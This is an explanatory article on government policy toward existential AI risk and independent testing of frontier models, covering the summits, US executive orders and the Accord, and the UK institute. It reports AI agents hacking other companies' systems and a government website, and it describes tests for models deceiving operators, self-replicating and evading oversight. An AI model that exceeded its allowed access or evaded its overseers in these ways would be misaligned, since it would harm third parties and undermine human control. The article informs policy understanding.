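# How national governments treat existential risk from AI and independent assessments of AI systems

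## What existential risk and independent assessment mean in government policy

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Governments began to discuss it together in 2023. Since then they have held four summits on AI, several have set up institutes that test AI models, and the European Union and some US states have passed laws on related dangers. Governments still disagree about how serious the risk is.

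Much of what is known about a new AI model's dangerous abilities comes from tests, usually run by the company that built it. An independent assessment is an examination of a model or its developer by a body that the developer does not own or direct. Governments also disagree about who should carry out these assessments and what should happen when the result is bad.

Both disagreements are mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models.

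### The risks officials have in mind

Catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage that need not threaten humanity's survival. A minister can consistently take catastrophic risk seriously and dismiss existential risk. She may fear that a model will help a small group build a biological weapon, which requires only a capable tool and people who mean harm. She may still regard extinction by a runaway AI as science fiction, because it would require a machine that defeats every attempt to stop it.

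Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, came close to this position in June 2025, when he announced that the federal government's model-testing centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and does not mention extinction or loss of control. Omitting these risks from a press statement is weaker than denying them, but a small centre's listed priorities do affect how it spends its time.

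The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These risks need not involve any deaths. For example, if thousands of firms had built their services on one model, a fault in it could spread to banks and hospitals across Europe. An EU official might worry about that and still think mass death too speculative a basis for legislation.

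Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term describes how harm comes about, not how large it is. An official can therefore accept that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) might escape from a test and break into another company's servers, but reject the claim that such escapes could end in extinction. Existential risk can also arise without loss of control, for example if people used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

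The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for a state testing body, translates loss of control into abilities that testers can look for: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously, and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. It also proposes tracking whether AI systems can help create more powerful ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A model that can deceive its operators may never do so, so a positive result is a warning about what the model can do but only weak evidence of how likely it is to do it.

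The same officials did not claim to know the likelihood. They attributed the fear of losing control to "some experts", and Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, acknowledged in her foreword that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising". In 2023, the UK government was roughly in the position of paying to test for a danger without having decided whether it was real.

In late September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order, which Business Today quoted in *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence, so a US document on Super Intelligence may concern only an ordinary chatbot. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in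 nearly every field, and Tom's Hardware warned of confusion in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### Who carries out an assessment

People who test AI models do broadly similar work, whoever employs them. They give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, and try to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. This is called pre-deployment evaluation if it happens before the public can use the model. Kinds of assessment differ in who does this work and who sets the terms.

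Developers test their own models. They have the fullest access, can start testing during training, and know the models better than anyone else, but they also stand to gain from releasing them. The UK government observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, that these evaluations had no common quality standard, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

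A developer can also bring in a third-party evaluator, a private or non-profit body outside both government and the company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on this arrangement. Indian Defense News reported in *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) that companies are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent external assessments, and set up independent board committees that receive the audit reports. The outside evaluator does not answer to the company's managers, which makes it more independent than an internal testing team. But the company picks the evaluator and can pick a different one the next year, and an evaluator that relies on the developer for access and future work is only partly independent.

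Government institutes do not have that commercial tie. The UK government also argued that it needed its own institute because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. It limited the institute's role, so the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute also does not aim to declare any system "safe", because an evaluation may miss some of a model's abilities.

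A government institute may still need a company's permission to assess its AI system. The US centre works with American developers through voluntary agreements. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, reported that the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. With a closed model, the company decides what outsiders see. Governments also have interests of their own. The US Department of Commerce has instructed the centre to assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, among other tasks.

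Scientific reviews summarise existing research for policymakers and do not test AI systems themselves. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one example. Such a review can correct the views of a government that has listened to only one company or laboratory. However, it cannot fill gaps in the research, and reviewers will not find results that developers keep to themselves.

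### The extinction statement and Bletchley Park

Concern about extinction from AI reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories.

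The statement was persuasive mainly because of who signed it. It contains no estimate of probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy proposal, so a supporter of a worldwide ban could sign it alongside someone who wanted only more research. Governments that took up the subject had to work out all three themselves.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China both attended, and 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but the governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They accepted that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended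 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier models, to be met through safety testing and other measures. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans, but did not require them to let outsiders assess their systems.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and agreed that models should be tested before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised an "increasing role" for themselves in seeing that external evaluations happen. China was not in this group, so although there was broad agreement at Bletchley that frontier AI could be dangerous, only the United States and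 countries friendly to it agreed on who should check it.

Two of those countries set up institutes in the month of the summit. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety. The US set up its institute under an executive order from President Joe Biden. Both institutes were meant to help their governments make their own technical judgements.

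### From safety towards adoption

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, widened the agenda. Leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed neither document. The ministers described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. Their statement, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes among severe risks a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

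The joint statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contains no thresholds. Its priorities, in Digital Watch's copy of the *AI Action Summit* statement (2025), start with access to AI and also include innovation, jobs and energy use. In one short paragraph on safety, the participants praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries endorsed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

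Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention loss of control, though Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

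On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that its main role was more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models and deal with industry. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. The centre's published list of tasks gives some support to both views. Most of the list describes testing, but the centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a matter of trade policy. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its present name. By November it had no permanent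 leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India built it around development: affordable access, skills, and the use of AI in science and public services. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the version of the declaration published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has a section on "secure and trusted AI" that recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", but it has nothing on loss of control or outside testing. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the text, and the number of endorsing countries and organisations later reached 91 (Telangana Today, 2026).

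The four declarations are better evidence of what governments were willing to say together than of how dangerous they thought AI was. None of the declarations binds a government, and a host has a large say in what its guests discuss. A country with no frontier developer also has good reason to care more about access to AI than about restraining companies based elsewhere. By 2026, the joint declaration no longer included the sentences on control that governments had accepted at Bletchley.

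### Five positions

Behind the joint texts, governments have gone separate ways, and their policies fall into five broad positions:

- The United States federal government puts American leadership in AI first and treats safety chiefly as a matter of national security.
- The United Kingdom runs a state institute that tests models and warns ministers, without power to stop a release.
- The European Union and several US states have written systemic or catastrophic risk into law and placed duties on developers.
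- China treats loss of control as a problem for the state to manage.
- Countries with little or no frontier development of their own ask for access to AI, for international control of it, or for both.

These are the positions of governments in office, and an election or an incident can change them. The US institute began under Biden, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. In October 2026, Trump's White House set up a Super Intelligence Force after a run of security incidents at AI companies and pressure from lawmakers and some industry executives. TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the group has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to the risks.

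## The United States federal government: leadership first, safety as national security

The Trump administration holds that the greatest danger in AI is that another country, above all China, will take the lead. In October 2026, after Trump had chosen him to run the Super Intelligence Force, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He argued that coming second would increase both known risks and those not yet identified, and that the leading country would be better placed to deal with them.

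The argument for American leadership in AI is about safety as well as power. It assumes that models able to find flaws in banks' software, or to help someone build a pathogen, will exist within a few years whatever the US government does. The country that has them first could study them, repair its own systems and equip its defenders before an enemy gets the same tools. Rules that slow American companies would shorten that lead without slowing anyone in China. If this is right, a government that fears mass death has a reason to want fewer rules at home.

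The argument works best for misuse by a foreign state. It works less well for loss of control, because an AI system that escapes its operators is dangerous whoever built it, and the leading country would probably be the first to build one. Defenders of the policy can reply that only a country well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and fix a problem. But that helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for the sake of caution, and Trump's main orders on AI set no conditions under which the United States would do so.

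### The first year: fewer rules, some testing

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Biden had used it to ask developers for safety evaluations and for reports on models with potential military applications, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January 2025. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy. The only fault in AI systems that the new order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

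Vice President JD Vance took this position on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, whose joint statement the United States refused to sign. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, quoted him saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Deseret News (2025) reported that he also called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", which suggests that part of his hostility was to the policing of speech.

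In the passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance described dangers from AI systems that do what their owners want. He accused hostile foreign powers of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He also said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, and he promised to block such efforts.

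The administration's main strategy document, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July. It opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". The foreword, in a copy posted online by Chiang, carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, three of Trump's senior advisers. But the plan has more about testing than Vance's speech might suggest. One section would put the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and the next covers investment in biosecurity.

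The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that wanted more attention to severe risks, welcomed the plan's recommendation to build up the science of evaluating AI systems and the role it gives CAISI in setting standards. The Institute also praised the plan's discussion of control and of interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The plan connects interpretability with the use of advanced AI in defence. Generals cannot safely give a task to a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, so a government can have good reason to work on control even if it does not believe that AI threatens humanity.

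The plan created no new duties for developers. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents classes the plan as applying mainly to government. The plan did suggest that regulators should, over time, look at using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that test results could therefore have regulatory consequences if they revealed a risk that an existing regime already covers. A bank regulator, for instance, might act on evidence that a model makes fraud easier, but it is harder to think of an existing regulator that would be responsible for a model that resists being switched off.

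### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025, after several states had passed AI laws, Trump issued an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty different ones (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes three complaints about state laws: that a patchwork is hard for companies to comply with, especially start-ups; that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models; and that some regulate beyond their borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

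A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump directed federal officials to act against state AI laws in other ways. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. Two federal regulators were to consider whether their own rules could override state laws, and the president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override them.

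Under the order, the draft law was to leave alone state powers over child safety, data centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, with room for other topics. Catastrophic risk is not among the named exemptions or the things the national framework should protect, which are children, free speech, copyright and communities. Officials could still have added it later, but in December 2025 Trump apparently did not think states needed room to act on it.

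The order reflects a view that the burden of proof lies with those who want more regulation. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described the administration's early policy as limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law could not steer AI towards the country's economic and security goals. This policy has advantages, because legislators who write rules for a technology they do not yet understand may regulate the wrong thing, and a large company can absorb the cost of a pointless rule more easily than a small competitor can. But it assumes that the first serious evidence will arrive in time for the government to respond.

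### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software. Axios reported that Mythos caused panic, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, and that Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" two months earlier, but White House officials were now working on guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models.

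They also considered giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to the models but no power to block their release. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought in May that the administration was moving towards "dominating AI by understanding it", though they found the signals inconsistent and ambiguous. They argued that testing would help the United States to lead, because armed forces and businesses will hesitate to use the most powerful models until they can trust them. They wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defence. Under it, he could bring AI companies together, protected from antitrust suits,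 to agree on conditions under which none of them would release a model with certain abilities. He could also survey them every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains neither proposal. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.

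If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This limited release may come well before the public can use the model. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

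All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Miami Herald reported that officials had considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump did not sign in May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. A&O Shearman wrote of two factions in the administration, one concerned with national security and one opposed to regulation, and the final text has something for each.

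*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, slightly overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation", since the Commerce Department had made its testing agreements a few weeks before. But with the order, the president personally endorsed testing before release and gave the central judgement to an intelligence agency with skills that few civilian bodies can match.

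Because the threshold depends on cyber ability alone, a model that was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or was unusually good at deceiving its operators. The tests may still reveal something about loss of control, since an AI agent that can break into a well-defended network could probably also break out of a poorly defended test environment. However, they would not show whether it tends to do such things without instructions.

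Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Prosecution fits cases where a criminal uses AI as a tool, but it fits less well when a company's agent breaks in on its own initiative, without anyone at the company intending it.

On 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about what it expected of them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the resulting rules and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. The government has good reason to classify a test of hacking ability, because the questions could help an attacker. It has less reason to hide the procedure from companies that may have to follow it. Outsiders who can see neither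 the test nor the procedure cannot judge whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. These agents were not working for a foreign government or a criminal. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

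The Accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, under which each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
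- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the external auditors.

Unlike the June order, the first commitment covers biological and chemical dangers. It also covers alignment, so it extends to a model that misbehaves without being asked to. Of the administration's main texts on AI, it comes closest to addressing loss of control, although the signatories did not use that phrase or mention extinction.

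Companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny probably would not have agreed to outside auditors. Companies can also change an accord quickly, which matters when the abilities of models change within months. The people who build the models also know the most about how they fail. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories promised to meet to develop those standards, and accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the commitments into law.

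The commitments are nevertheless a weak basis for independent assessment. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but not whether those controls are adequate. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to send them to the government, publish them or withhold a model after a bad report.

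Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. But Microsoft had agreed in the spring to let the Commerce Department test its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to adopt the name Super Intelligence for artificial intelligence. The White House said current systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers coined the older term seventy years ago. The legal meaning stays the same for now, but the order gave officials 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition. A definition that covered only the most capable models would create a legal category for frontier AI, which could help anyone who later wanted to regulate it, while one that covered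 every chatbot would change little.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

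The Force must report by 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI. It will also examine how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other incidents involving AI. This may be its most useful work, because a government cannot respond quickly to an escaped agent if it hears of the escape only when the company chooses to report it.

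The group's charter limits how far it is likely to go, because it asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton said he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries. But the broader question of the government's role is still open, and the president can extend the Force's life or hand its work to a permanent agency.

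The membership is senior and includes Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. Most of them have spent their careers in security, finance or politics. That experience suits dealing with foreign adversaries and hacked power stations, but they will depend on others, most obviously the government's own testing centre, to tell them whether a company's evidence about alignment is sound.

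Trump's view of the larger question had not obviously changed. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Chinese President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Townhall, a conservative outlet sympathetic to Trump, wrote that claims about imminent attacks by rogue AI are often based more on science fiction than on the state of the technology. That is a fair criticism of some predictions of extinction, but it is harder to apply to unauthorised hacking, which two of the companies had already reported and all six signatories of the Accord had promised to prevent.

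### How much federal documents cover each risk

Speeches and orders show what a president chooses to emphasise. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the federal government's wider output, using 684 documents from the AGORA archive that deal directly with AI. Their last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They include laws, executive orders, agency documents and bills that never passed.

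A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on each of 24 kinds of risk. A document received 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 if it described specific measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers chose this model after comparing several models with human experts on six documents, which is a small test given that the model did all the scoring. Some of the results most relevant to catastrophic and existential risk follow.

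| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

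Loss of control differs from better-known risks in how rarely documents mention it. Only about one in eighteen mentions AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control. When officials and legislators do raise it, they go into detail 26 per cent of the time, the same rate as for privacy. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it in detail.

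The row on interacting agents now looks the most outdated. Nine of the 684 documents mention this risk. Six months after the collection ended, OpenAI explained how its autonomous agents had coordinated during a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The count for competition looks high. The category is meant to cover races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, but the classifier may have included documents that simply urge America to win. The count for weapons is also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud.

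Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with 272 experts' judgements of how vulnerable different parts of the economy are, and their main finding was that the two did not match. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad area of risk mention it. National security appears in 415 documents, more than any other sector, and 68 per cent of those treat it in detail. Federal officials were thus already viewing AI largely as a national security matter before Mythos.

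The study cannot show whether a risk is under-regulated. It excludes classified documents, in which officials might well discuss a dangerous model more frankly, and general laws that also apply to AI. It also counts a minor bill and a major executive order equally. Most of the period falls under Biden, so the low count for loss of control reflects federal practice over several years and should not be attributed to Trump alone.

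### Dissent in Congress

Some members of Congress take the danger to humanity more seriously than the White House does. Cybernews reported that several Democrats and Republicans called for more action in autumn 2026, alarmed by researchers' warnings that people building AI believe it could kill humans within a decade.

The disagreement predates the recent incidents. In July 2023, a Senate subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley heard Bengio and another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, warn that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. At the same hearing, Amodei focused on biological weapons, a danger the administration now acknowledges.

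Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a year before the Accord. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and bar them from deploying those systems if they refused. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would assess the likelihood of loss of control, misuse by adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, and would advise Congress on permanent oversight of AI.

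Despite their different politics, the bill and the Accord both rely on testing by people outside the company. The senators would make the testing compulsory and give the results to the government. Supporters of the administration can object that such a programme would delay American models while Chinese developers carried on, and that the Energy Department, despite its experience with nuclear weapons, might not be able to test new models as fast as companies produce them. Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to build up the government's expertise first, by passing bills to expand public computing resources for AI research and recruit AI specialists, and by giving NIST more money. These measures would help any future testing programme, compulsory or not.

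## The United Kingdom: a state institute that tests models and warns ministers

The British government built its own expertise in AI before deciding what to require of developers. At the end of November 2026, it still had no law specifically for companies that build frontier models. It relies mainly on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, often before release, and tells ministers what it finds.

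The case for a state institute is that a government that cannot measure a risk has to rely on other people's assessments of it. The people who know most about frontier AI either have a product to sell or disagree with one another. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

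Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and then also the prime minister's AI adviser, worried most about how fast the technology moves compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Researchers who already know how to test models can start on a new one at once, while a government that began hiring after an accident might lose a year.

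AISI also needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. A company may share less if it expects the government to use the results against it, so ministers have a practical reason not to regulate early. And any detailed rules written in 2023 would have relied on guesses about what later models could do.

Ministers can use AISI's findings both at home and abroad. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. In the same month, two ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, also said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that many countries wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other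 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so AISI's skill in testing gives the government some influence it would otherwise lack.

### From Sunak to Burnham

The institute originated in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The developers warned Sunak that AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect employment, national security and the work of the state. Sunak recalled that the speed was "surprising even to them", according to The Star. The government had little means of checking such claims itself, and it launched the institute that November.

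Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). After taking office, ministers repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, and at London Tech Week in June 2025. But a year into the new government there was no bill and apparently not even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Later that year, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still described the bill as forthcoming.

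Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for most of that first year, took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, where he announced the institute's new name, he warned that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic", according to City AM. The government's press announcement did not include this warning.

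Kyle (2025) was clearer ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

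Even so, most of Kyle's letter is about crime and national security. He put risks from the models near the end, among future dangers, and the one new team he described would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The name change did alter AISI's priorities, but it did not mean that the government had rejected the possibility of losing control of AI.

Narayan, a former technology investor, became a junior minister with responsibility for AI in autumn 2025. Transformer reported that, before his appointment, he had told a conference that people concerned about catastrophic risks and those concerned about more immediate ones should talk in a "'yes, and' way" instead of choosing between the two kinds of risk. In March 2026, he told Parliament that research on AI safety would give Britain the best evidence for dealing with the "uncertain trajectories that advanced AI could take" (Narayan,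 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that week that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with a "sharpening geopolitical environment". AI was at first a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table but later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to do so.

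In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Burnham faced questions about the dangers of AI in the Commons the same day. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to keep the country safe.

Narayan was more direct in a speech the following month, telling developers to "build machines that leave us human beings in charge". He said a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He cited an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and accessed private data.

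### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

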